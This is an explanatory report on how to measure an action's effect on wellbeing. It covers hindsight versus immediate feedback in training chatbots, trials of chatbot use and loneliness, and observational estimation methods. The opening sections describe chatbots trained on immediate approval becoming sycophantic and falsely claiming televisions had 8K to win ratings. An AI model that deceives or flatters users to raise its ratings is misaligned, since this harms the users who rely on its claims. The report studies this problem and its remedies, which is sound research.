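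Training a model on people's immediate approval can reward the wrong behaviour. In *PRISM-X* (2026), training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and people later rewarded both tendencies in their ratings. The experiment didn't measure whether this harmed anyone. *Position* (2026) argues that such training favours immediate comfort even when disagreement would serve a person better.

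In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters give better feedback after seeing the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution might choose from three, but only the chatbot can see the televisions' features. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy an unsuitable product. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $625 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $500 gives 0.8.

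A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer during training. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. With hindsight feedback, the model first simulated the purchase and its result, so the customer learned whether the television had 8K before comparing the conversations. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K when none did. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

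The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot. The participants rated the chatbot, and then those who had bought something learned whether the product met their requirement. All the participants rated the chatbot again, and the buyers decided whether to return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
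|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served its customers better. However, the purchases were imaginary and the researchers assigned the requirements, so no participant experienced the consequences of a bad choice.

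Liang and colleagues explain the result by separating two expected values:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs
hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs.

Here s is the state of the world after the conversation, and U(s) is the utility the user can expect from there. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by helping the user or by making the user too optimistic, but excess optimism doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulator. The researchers therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead.

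That argument covers deception but not honest error. If a simulator wrongly predicts that every training course leads to a job, the chatbot will still learn to recommend courses. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to reveal whether a television had a certain feature, and even there training worked better when the simulated customer got all the facts rather than some of them. Simulating two years of a jobseeker's life would require knowing how courses affect people, which is the hard part of the problem. The researchers accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

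The simulated raters are another weakness. *PRISM-X* reports that simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike than real ones, and that their feedback changed differently over several turns of conversation.

Developers could instead wait and ask real people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement at the time of a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later, and that methods should take account of when people give their judgements. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measurements collected over long periods, such as signs that users are losing skills, into rewards for training. One practical obstacle, which *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out, is that wellbeing changes slowly while developers update AI systems quickly. For example, a company that waited a year to learn whether a model's career advice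 had helped would probably have replaced the model by then.

Later outcomes also depend on things other than the model's advice, so confounding remains a problem. A model trained on these outcomes alone might learn to favour the advice it tended to give to people whose lives were already going well.

### Why learned scores go wrong

A learned score can be wrong because the raters misjudge welfare, because they differ from the people affected, or because the system applies the score to situations unlike its training data. Developers need to know which of these caused an error, since the remedies differ.

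Adding raters won't correct a misjudgement that they all share. Healthy people, for example, may agree with one another while overestimating how bad a disability is. Discarding pairs on which raters disagree won't correct the mistake either, and can make it look like solid evidence. Developers need evidence from people who have lived with the outcome, especially because a system may learn to manipulate its raters.

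When the raters differ from the people affected, developers can ask the people affected. The workers who labelled ETHICS came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and for the utilitarianism task they ranked scenarios as a typical American would. The raters' country may not matter much for clear-cut cases. On another ETHICS task, about everyday morality, annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels. It probably matters more for trade-offs such as money against free time.

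Models that learn from written text have a similar problem, because rich countries produce so much of that text. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but language models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. A system that relied on those predictions could undervalue a cash grant in the countries where it would do the most good. Giving a model research findings from under-represented countries reduced its errors but left a significant gap.

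Good raters don't guarantee good scores in unfamiliar situations. In Farid and colleagues' tests, the two models that scored highest in English got 0.99 each on utilitarianism questions, but 0.46 and 0.42 on the same questions in Hindi. The labels were the same in both languages, so different raters can't explain the drop. One of these models got 0.14 in Arabic, far worse than guessing, which suggests that garbled answers or translations, rather than poor judgement, caused some of the loss.

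In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave language models fabricated research about imaginary conditions, such as having a dinosaur companion. The research linked one condition to higher life satisfaction and another to lower. The researchers then asked about conditions that the research hadn't mentioned, whose wording fell between the two. Three of the four models gave these conditions scores in between.

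Programmes with similar descriptions don't reliably have similar effects. In Zezulka and Genin's Swiss estimates, a computer course helped unemployed people but a job-search programme didn't, although the two sound about equally useful. They found this by comparing what happened to people in different programmes. A model that scores descriptions doesn't make that comparison.

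## Measuring an action's effect by experiment

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who gets a programme, then later compare the people who got it with the people who didn't. A scoring model leaves out this comparison.

### Why chance removes confounding

Take the case in which €500 of training's apparent €900 gain came from keener people signing up. If T = 1 for people who took the course and T = 0 for everyone else, the gap in earnings has two parts:

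E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]).

The service can observe only the total of two parts. The part before the bracket is the effect of the course on the people who took it, here €400. The bracket is the confounding, the €500 gap that would exist even if nobody had taken the course.

If a lottery assigns the places, keenness no longer influences who gets one. Neither does health, family support or anything else that affects earnings, including things nobody recorded. The bracketed term is then zero on average, so the gap estimates the effect.

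A lottery can still put more of the keen people in one group by luck. The standard error measures how far luck is likely to move the estimate:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome in each group and n is the number of people in it. Say 200 jobseekers get counselling and 200 don't, their average life satisfaction a year later is 6.3 and 6.0, and the SD is 2 in both groups. The estimated effect is 0.3 and the standard error is √(4/200 + 4/200) = 0.2. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true effect in about 95% of such experiments. Here it runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so counselling might do nothing, or it might do nearly as much good as losing a job does harm.

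### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. An estimate is significant, by the usual convention, when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80% of them to clear that bar the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With n people in each arm of the trial and an SD of σ in both, the standard error is σ√(2/n), and detecting an effect of size δ takes

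n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ².

Detecting a change of 0.1 points in life satisfaction, with an SD of 2, requires 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.01, or about 6,300 people in each arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so an effect of 0.05 points requires about 25,000 people per arm. An effect of 0.7 points, the average drop associated with losing a job, requires only about 130.

Many worthwhile welfare effects are therefore too small for an ordinary trial to detect reliably. At the British price of a WELLBY, a gain of 0.1 points for a year is worth about £1,600 per person, so a programme that achieved it for £500 would be worth far more than it cost. A trial with 1,000 people in each arm would detect that gain only about one time in five. Any significant estimate of the gain would also be exaggerated, because an estimate from a trial of that size has to reach 0.175 points to be significant. An agency that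 ended every programme without a significant result would end many that were worth funding.

Software makes this worse because one change to a product can reach a great many people at almost no cost. If an update to a chatbot lowered the life satisfaction of 100 million users by 0.01 points for a year, the loss would be a million WELLBYs. An experiment would need about 630,000 people in each arm to detect it.

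Even if the employment service enrolled all 10,000 of its jobseekers in a trial, it might not learn enough. With 2,500 people each in training, cash, counselling and no help, it would have a 94% chance of detecting cash's effect of 0.20 points, a 42% chance of detecting counselling's effect of 0.10 points, and a 14% chance of detecting training's effect of 0.05 points. It would also probably fail to detect the 0.10-point difference between the effects of cash and counselling.

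A trial needs fewer people if researchers ask about life satisfaction before it as well as after. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier one removes 36% of the variance and reduces the number of people needed from 6,300 to about 4,000. Researchers can also choose an outcome that the action affects more strongly, such as loneliness, though it covers less of what makes a life go well.

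### A large survey that can't settle cause

The question of whether chatbots are good for their users is a useful test of these methods, because researchers have tried several designs and got conflicting answers.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Network Open) has the most participants, and reports a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. About a tenth used AI at least daily. After adjustment for age, gender, income and similar features, people who used it every day scored 1.1 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it. Daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

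Having so many respondents makes the standard error small, but that reduces only the uncertainty due to chance, not the confounding. Depressed people may turn to chatbots for company, or something the survey didn't measure, such as an existing psychiatric illness, may lead to both depression and AI use. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit these explanations as well as they fit the idea that AI use causes depression. Daily users also differed from other respondents in ways the survey did record. About 34% of them had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 18% of the others.

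Some evidence suggests that loneliness drives chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. The researchers didn't randomly assign chatbot use in that study either, so an experiment is needed to test whether seeking company from chatbots makes people lonelier.

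### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first long trials of chatbot use, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the fall might have come from holidays or the change of season.

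The first version of the paper also reported that voice users ended up less lonely than text users, after adjusting for time spent chatting. This adjustment reintroduces the confounding that randomisation was meant to remove. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16, so at six minutes a day the adjustment compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

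People who used the chatbot more did worse in both versions. Although this finding comes from a randomised trial, it is the same kind of evidence as the JAMA survey, because participants chose how much to chat.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots as companions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that people who had such conversations every day for a week also felt less lonely. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect.

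*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a University of British Columbia (UBC) study, tested whether a chatbot's relief of loneliness lasts. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot eased negative mood more than journalling did, but was no better at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*).

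A much bigger French trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone.

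*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away. It randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group was less lonely (by 0.10 SD) and saw people in person more often (by 0.18 SD). Their emotional state, broader psychological wellbeing and working hours didn't change detectably.

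*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) evaluated Mindsurf, an app that includes a chatbot and uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, among 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild psychological distress. According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), over six months, free access improved mental health by about 0.3 SD and cut the share of women with at least moderate depression by 12.6 percentage points. The benefits lasted even though the share of women actively using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 22% at three months.

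### Why the results differ

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted with an empathetic chatbot | Other activities, or talking to a person | 15 minutes to a week | Less lonely |
| Li | Texted a supportive chatbot | One-sentence journal | Two weeks | Better mood, no less lonely |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had daily personal talks with AI | Usual habits | 28 days | Lonelier, less satisfied |
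| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Gave up AI for one day | Two weeks | Less lonely |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Had access to a mental health app | No access | Six months | Less depressed and anxious |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what they measured and when. A conversation can comfort someone for an evening without changing how many people they see that week. The short experiments measured that comfort, and the UBC trial also found some. After several weeks, loneliness probably depends more on time with other people, and the French participants were eating alone more often. People may also follow a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who had discussed topics such as their health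 with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but doing so didn't improve their wellbeing.

The UBC and French results differ less than they seem to. With about 100 students in each arm, and without adjusting for initial loneliness, the UBC trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. The French plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), allowed for 4,000 people per arm, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. If Sam had made students lonelier by 0.1 SD, the UBC researchers would probably have missed it. UBC cautions that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, but the study doesn't rule that out either.

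The comparison group also matters. People in the French control group carried on as usual, and many presumably kept using AI. People in the treatment group got both a chatbot and an instruction to discuss their feelings and worries with it every day for a month. The plan names rumination as one way the conversations could do harm, but dwelling on problems in a diary might do the same harm. A third group writing about the same topics would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

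Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the students who texted each other in the UBC trial had briefly met in person before they started. This gave them an advantage unrelated to texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review of the evidence, makes the same point and adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The trial is therefore better evidence of how this chatbot compares with keeping a journal than of how chatbots compare with people.

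Participants in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some of them asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. The trial therefore mainly measured the effect of losing a practical assistant, while the French trial measured the effect of gaining a confidant. Both suggest that AI can displace human company, either by giving practical help that people would otherwise ask each other for or by taking the place of a human confidant.

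In the deactivation trial, the effect of giving up AI on loneliness didn't vary with how much time people said they spent on AI each day. This also casts doubt on the idea that heavy use makes people lonely, because if it did, giving up AI ought to help heavy users most. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

The women in the Mexican trial were in distress to begin with, which left more room for improvement than among students who were seldom very lonely. Mindsurf also restricts its chatbot to topics informed by cognitive behavioural therapy and includes a mood diary and audio exercises, so the 0.3 SD is the effect of the whole package. That makes it a poor predictor of what a general-purpose assistant does for the average adult. On present evidence, a better forecast is a slight rise in loneliness over a few weeks. UBC's researchers think a chatbot might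 help very isolated people, but nobody has yet run a comparable trial on them.

### Dropouts, expectations and many outcomes

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start of a trial, but they can become different as people leave. In the deactivation trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group, which may explain the gap. If people with busy social lives were more likely to leave the one-day group, those who stayed would be lonelier on average than the original group, and giving up AI would look better than it was.

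To handle dropout, Zhao and colleagues assumed that, among people with similar recorded answers, those who left would have answered like those who stayed. Giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts led to similar estimates. A stricter check, which the French plan includes, is to trim the group with fewer dropouts until both have the same completion rate. Here that means discarding either the loneliest or the least lonely 14% or so of the two-week group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this can shift the group's average by about 0.25 SD in either direction, two and a half times the estimated effect. Such lopsided dropout is unlikely, and using people's earlier answers would narrow the range, but even a less lopsided dropout could account for an effect of 0.10 SD.

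Some people stay in a trial but don't do what they agreed to. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% fully complied. Researchers normally compare everyone as assigned, including those who didn't comply, because people who can't manage two weeks without AI probably differ from those who can, and dropping them would bring confounding back. This comparison gives the effect of being asked to stop, which is somewhat smaller than the effect of stopping if the request works only by getting people to stop.

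People know whether they have a chatbot, so a trial can't give the control group a placebo as a drug trial can. Participants may report what they think the researchers hope to hear, or feel better because they expect to. Having the control group give up AI for a day was meant to reduce this problem, since both groups then took part in a study about giving up AI, but it may not have eliminated it. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did (0.43 SD), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, time on the site didn't differ significantly between the groups. If people underreported their AI use, they could have underreported their loneliness too. The records are noisy, though, and cover only ChatGPT.

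Expectations are a bigger worry for the Mexican result, because the women knew they had received something meant to help them. This is less of a worry for the French result, because people who spent a month having pleasant conversations would, if anything, have been inclined to say the conversations had helped.

Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If an action has no effect on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers guard against this by naming their main outcomes in advance and by requiring stronger evidence when they test several together. In its plan, the French team grouped its outcomes into three families (wellbeing, relationships and time spent with others) and included a correction for multiple tests within each.

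Zhao and colleagues had also named loneliness as a main outcome in advance. They reported a p-value of 0.028 (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect), without correcting for their two other main outcomes. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by three, which gives 0.084 and is no longer significant. They also replaced their registered analysis, which compared people at the start and end, with one that used all five surveys, although they say an analysis closer to the original gave similar estimates. But the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the trial (by 0.16 SD), and that result was still significant after correction. Together, these results are decent evidence that giving up AI reduced loneliness a little, but another trial should repeat the finding before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

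### Limits on experimenting with people

Such trials are expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid each participant $22.25 for the surveys, plus the bonus for staying off AI. At those rates, a trial with 6,300 people in each arm would cost about $820,000 in participant payments alone, before allowing for dropouts.

Trials also need people who agree to take part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants, and left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. The people excluded may be those whose lives would change most without it. People who don't use AI at all are also getting harder to find, which is one reason for studying what happens when users stop. But stopping isn't simply the reverse of starting, because someone who used to ask colleagues for help may not go back to doing so within two weeks.

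By the time a trial is over, the product may have changed. The OpenAI and MIT trial, the UBC trial and the British advice trial all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable models. Researchers can still learn general lessons from such trials, for instance that comfort in the moment doesn't guarantee less loneliness later, but the exact effect sizes go out of date.

A company with millions of users could randomly assign them to different versions of its chatbot and get the 630,000 people per arm needed to detect an effect as small as 0.01 points. But it automatically records only clicks and time spent, so to measure welfare it would have to ask a great many people how their lives are going. Users who accepted the terms of service also haven't knowingly agreed to an experiment on their loneliness.

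Withholding help raises a different ethical problem. Half of the distressed women in the Mexican trial started without the app. Withholding help is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it works, or when there isn't enough for everyone and a lottery is a fair way to share it, as in Rwanda. Researchers also have to protect participants from harm the treatment might cause. Mindsurf's chatbot had safeguards to detect acute distress, and staff reviewed worrying messages. The French researchers chose not to read participants' conversations, which protected their privacy but made it harder to find out why the conversations did harm.

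Even a well-run trial usually follows only the people in it, and only for weeks or months, so it misses effects on their friends and in later years. Some experiments would also be unethical. No ethics board would let researchers pick people at random to lose their jobs, for example, so estimates of how unemployment affects welfare have to come from records of people who lost their jobs in other ways.

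## Estimating effects without an experiment

Most programmes are never tested in a trial. Researchers have run trials on fewer than 1% of America's roughly 5,000 job-training programmes, according to *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026). For the rest, an agency has only observational data, which are records of people who received a programme, or went without it, for reasons other than chance. Statisticians have several methods for estimating effects from such records. Economists who checked these methods against trials sometimes found close agreement and sometimes found errors several times larger than the effect itself.

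### How confounding can hide a benefit

Confounding made training look better than it was when keen people signed up for it. It can also make a useful course look harmful. Suppose an employment service mostly sends people with low past earnings on a course, and a year later its records look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Past earnings | Took the course | Average earnings | Didn't take it | Average earnings | Difference |
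|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | €9,500 | 200 | €8,000 | +€1,500 |
| High | 200 | €20,500 | 800 | €20,000 | +€500 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | €11,700 | 1,000 | €17,600 | −€5,900 |

Among people with similar past earnings, those who took the course earned more than those who didn't. Since 80% of participants came from the low-earning group, their average gain was 0.8 × €1,500 + 0.2 × €500, or €1,300. Participants overall still earned €5,900 less than non-participants because most of them had low earnings to begin with, so a system that learned from the bottom row would stop offering the course.

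### What the comparison assumes

The €1,300 estimate is right only if, among people with the same recorded features, taking the course was unrelated to what they would have earned without it. Statisticians call this assumption unconfoundedness, or no unmeasured confounding. It fails if caseworkers picked the most motivated of the low earners, because part of the €1,500 would then be due to motivation. The service can't check the assumption directly, since nobody observes what participants would have earned without the course.

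The comparison also needs overlap, meaning that for every kind of person who took the course there are similar people who didn't. If the service had sent every low earner on the course, there would be only high earners to compare them with. A regression would still produce an estimate by extending the pattern among high earners to low earners, but that would be guesswork. Researchers can at least check the data for overlap and drop participants who have no counterpart, although the estimate then no longer covers those people.

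### Matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation

Matching compares each participant with non-participants who have the same features. The table does this for one feature, but exact matches quickly become rare as researchers add more. Chetty and colleagues calculate that sorting Americans by county, industry in two earlier years, and earnings decile in five earlier years gives about 10 trillion combinations, or 100,000 for every working-age adult. Researchers therefore match people who are only roughly alike, or use a model.

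Weighting uses the propensity score, e(x), the chance that a person with features x gets the treatment. In the table it is 80% for low earners and 20% for high earners. Each non-participant gets a weight of e(x) / (1 − e(x)), or 4 for low earners and 0.25 for high earners. The 200 low-earning non-participants then count as 800 people and the 800 high-earning ones count as 200, the same mix as among the participants. Their weighted average is €10,400, €1,300 below the participants' €11,700. The weights become very large when nearly everyone of some type gets treated. At a propensity of 99%, one non-participant counts as 99 people, so a few unusual cases can determine the estimate.

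Researchers can also train an outcome model, m(x), on non-participants to predict what a person with features x would earn without the course. The doubly robust estimator combines this model with the weights:

effect = (1/N₁) Σ [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] over participants
− (1/N₁) Σ [e(xᵢ) / (1 − e(xᵢ))] · [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] over non-participants,

where N₁ is the number of participants and Yᵢ is what person i earned. The top line compares participants' earnings with the model's predictions. The bottom line corrects for the model's average error among non-participants, after weighting them to resemble participants.

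Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts €7,000 for low earners instead of €8,000, but is right about high earners. The top line is then 0.8 × €2,500 + 0.2 × €500 = €2,100, which is too high. In the bottom line, 200 low earners with a weight of 4 each earned €1,000 more than predicted, which comes to €800 per participant. Subtracting this gives €1,300 again. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero in each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct if either model is right.

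In double machine learning, researchers use flexible machine-learning models to predict both the treatment and the outcome. They split the data into, say, five portions and make the predictions for each portion with models trained on the other four, so that nobody's own outcome influences their prediction. The method protects against badly fitting models but not against missing information. If the records don't include people's motivation, neither model can adjust for it.

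### LaLonde's test

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested the nonexperimental methods of his day on the National Supported Work programme, whose effect was already known from a trial. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) describes his work and repeats it with modern tools. The programme gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. The men were former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. In LaLonde's sample, the trial showed that it raised men's yearly earnings by $886.

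LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys. In the year before the programme, these men earned about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for participants. A raw comparison suggested that the programme had reduced earnings by $8,870 or $15,578, depending on the survey. Adjusting for everything in the data, including earlier earnings, changed the estimated effects to −$805 and −$1,228, which still had the wrong sign. Other models gave estimates as high as $1,714, and checking how well each model fitted the data didn't show which one to believe.

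The result seemed less damning in 1999, when Dehejia and Wahba studied a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings on record. Using propensity scores, they came close to the trial's result for that subset, $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied about ten methods to the same men and found that many came close to the trial's result with the larger survey. With the smaller survey, after they trimmed the data to improve overlap, every estimate was negative while the trial benchmark was $306, though the margins of error were wide.

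After trimming, the methods mostly gave similar estimates. But Imbens and Xu used a placebo test to show that these estimates could still all be wrong. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it began, when the true effect had to be zero. The trial data gave roughly zero. Every method that used the survey data gave a large negative number, even with the larger survey, where the main estimates had looked right. The close match between those estimates and the trial result may therefore have been partly luck, and a researcher without a trial could not have known how close the estimates were.

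Effects on particular kinds of people were even harder to estimate. In the trial data, estimates for participants with different features ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the larger survey as the comparison, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative, although the average was about right. A system that used the survey-based estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many people the programme helped.

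Imbens and Xu advise researchers to first find out how people came to get the treatment, since unconfoundedness is most believable when the reasons are well understood and recorded. They think securing overlap often matters more than the choice of method, and they recommend routine placebo tests. A study of Massachusetts lottery players, which used six years of earnings data from before the win, passed such a test.

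### Finding twins in tax records

LaLonde's larger survey covered about 16,000 people and had little information about each. Today's tax records cover nearly everyone and go back decades. Chetty (2026) reported an early attempt to use them in *Policies to Increase Economic Mobility*, a set of lecture slides from June. Starting from 170 million working-age Americans, Chetty's team matched each trainee to everyone of the same age, sex, race and state whose earnings had been in the same twentieth of the distribution in each of the three previous years.

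For programmes in 13 cities, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with trial results and a root mean squared error of $1,272 a year. (This error measure gives extra weight to large misses.) Models like LaLonde's had errors of about $3,500 to $3,600, whether they used data on 16,000 people or 9 million.

The full paper, released in November, uses double machine learning instead of exact matching and has a broader test. Chetty and colleagues compared their estimates with those from 37 trials of 24 programmes, which ranged from technology courses to subsidised jobs for welfare recipients, and found a correlation of 0.93. The typical error due to bias was $1,717, compared with $4,485 for LaLonde's model on the same trials.

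Information about past work made the most difference. The error was $10,603 with only demographic features such as age, sex and marital status, $3,822 with only work history, and $1,717 with work history, demographics and neighbourhood combined. Both the flexible model and the additional information were needed to reach $1,717. An ordinary regression with the same data had an error of $2,698, and the flexible model had an error of $3,279 when it used only LaLonde's variables.

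Trials avoid this bias, but most are small, and the typical trial in the comparison had an error of $2,126 from chance alone. Estimates from tax records had a total error of $2,073 with as many participants as the records usually cover, or $2,257 with only the trials' participants. By this measure, the two kinds of evidence are about equally accurate. Estimates from records can also be more up to date. For Year Up United, a programme for young adults, a trial in 2013–14 found a gain of $9,627 a year, and the estimate from records was $10,116 for the same people. Estimates from records also showed the gain rising from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017.

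The true effects varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of $5,699, so this accuracy is enough to tell an excellent programme from a useless one, but not to choose between similar programmes. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the estimates have to differ by about $5,700 to meet the usual 95% standard. Estimates this accurate wouldn't help the invented employment service choose between a €400 gain and a €500 gain.

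Unconfoundedness also clearly failed, as a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. The researchers attribute this partly to the many adults who join a course just after losing a job. Earlier tax records can't show that loss, so the model predicted too much income for these adults in the year they joined. The effect of the job loss soon faded and later predictions were close, but an agency that judged a course by its first year would have been misled. When the researchers left out the welfare-to-work and subsidised-job programmes, the estimated bias fell to zero, which suggests that the method works less well for welfare recipients than for typical trainees.

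The researchers limit their claim to training programmes for adults with a work history. They measured earnings, and few governments have five years of life satisfaction data for their whole population. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the work.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

More data doesn't always help. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments on Facebook advertisements, with more than 5,000 features for each user. Facebook had randomly divided each advertiser's audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. The researchers set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without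 an experiment would have to do.

They measured lift, which is the percentage by which seeing the ad raised the share of people who did what the advertiser wanted. The medians were as follows:

| What the advertiser wanted | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
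| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was usually more accurate than a raw comparison, but it was less accurate in about a fifth of cases. An advertiser who relied on it would have overestimated how much ads sold by a factor of almost five.

### What decides who gets treated

Both teams used double machine learning on very large datasets, and the Facebook dataset had far more features per person. The main difference was what determined who got treated and whether the researchers had data on it.

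People who join a training course differ from others mostly in ways that also affect their past earnings. Someone with poor health, few skills or an unreliable employer will usually have had several years of low or falling income. Adjusting for past earnings in tax records therefore removes much of the confounding, even though the records don't contain its causes.

People see a Facebook ad only if they open Facebook, and those who are online more also buy more online. An auction then chooses the ad, partly on Facebook's prediction that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Facebook updates that prediction constantly, but Gordon and colleagues had it only from the first auction in which each user was considered, and most of their other features dated from the Sunday before the campaign. So the ad went to the people most likely to buy, judged by information the researchers didn't have.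 They call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", and doubt that advertising platforms will find it worthwhile to store the data needed to solve it.

Ads also have small effects, so any bias is larger relative to the effect being measured. In the median experiment on final steps, seeing the ad changed the behaviour of about two people in 10,000. Even a slight difference between the groups could be larger than this effect. The better training programmes, by contrast, raised earnings by thousands of dollars.

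The survey by Perlis and colleagues that linked daily AI use to depression looks like weak evidence of an effect, because they didn't know how depressed people had been before they started using AI. Similarly, when Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect of job training without accounting for past earnings, their estimate was off by more than $10,000.

### Learning from a system's own logs

An AI system that chooses actions by predicting who will do well has the same problem as Facebook's auction. If it offers courses to the people it expects to find work, its logs will show that people who were offered courses found work. A system retrained on those logs would treat the jobs as an effect of the courses.

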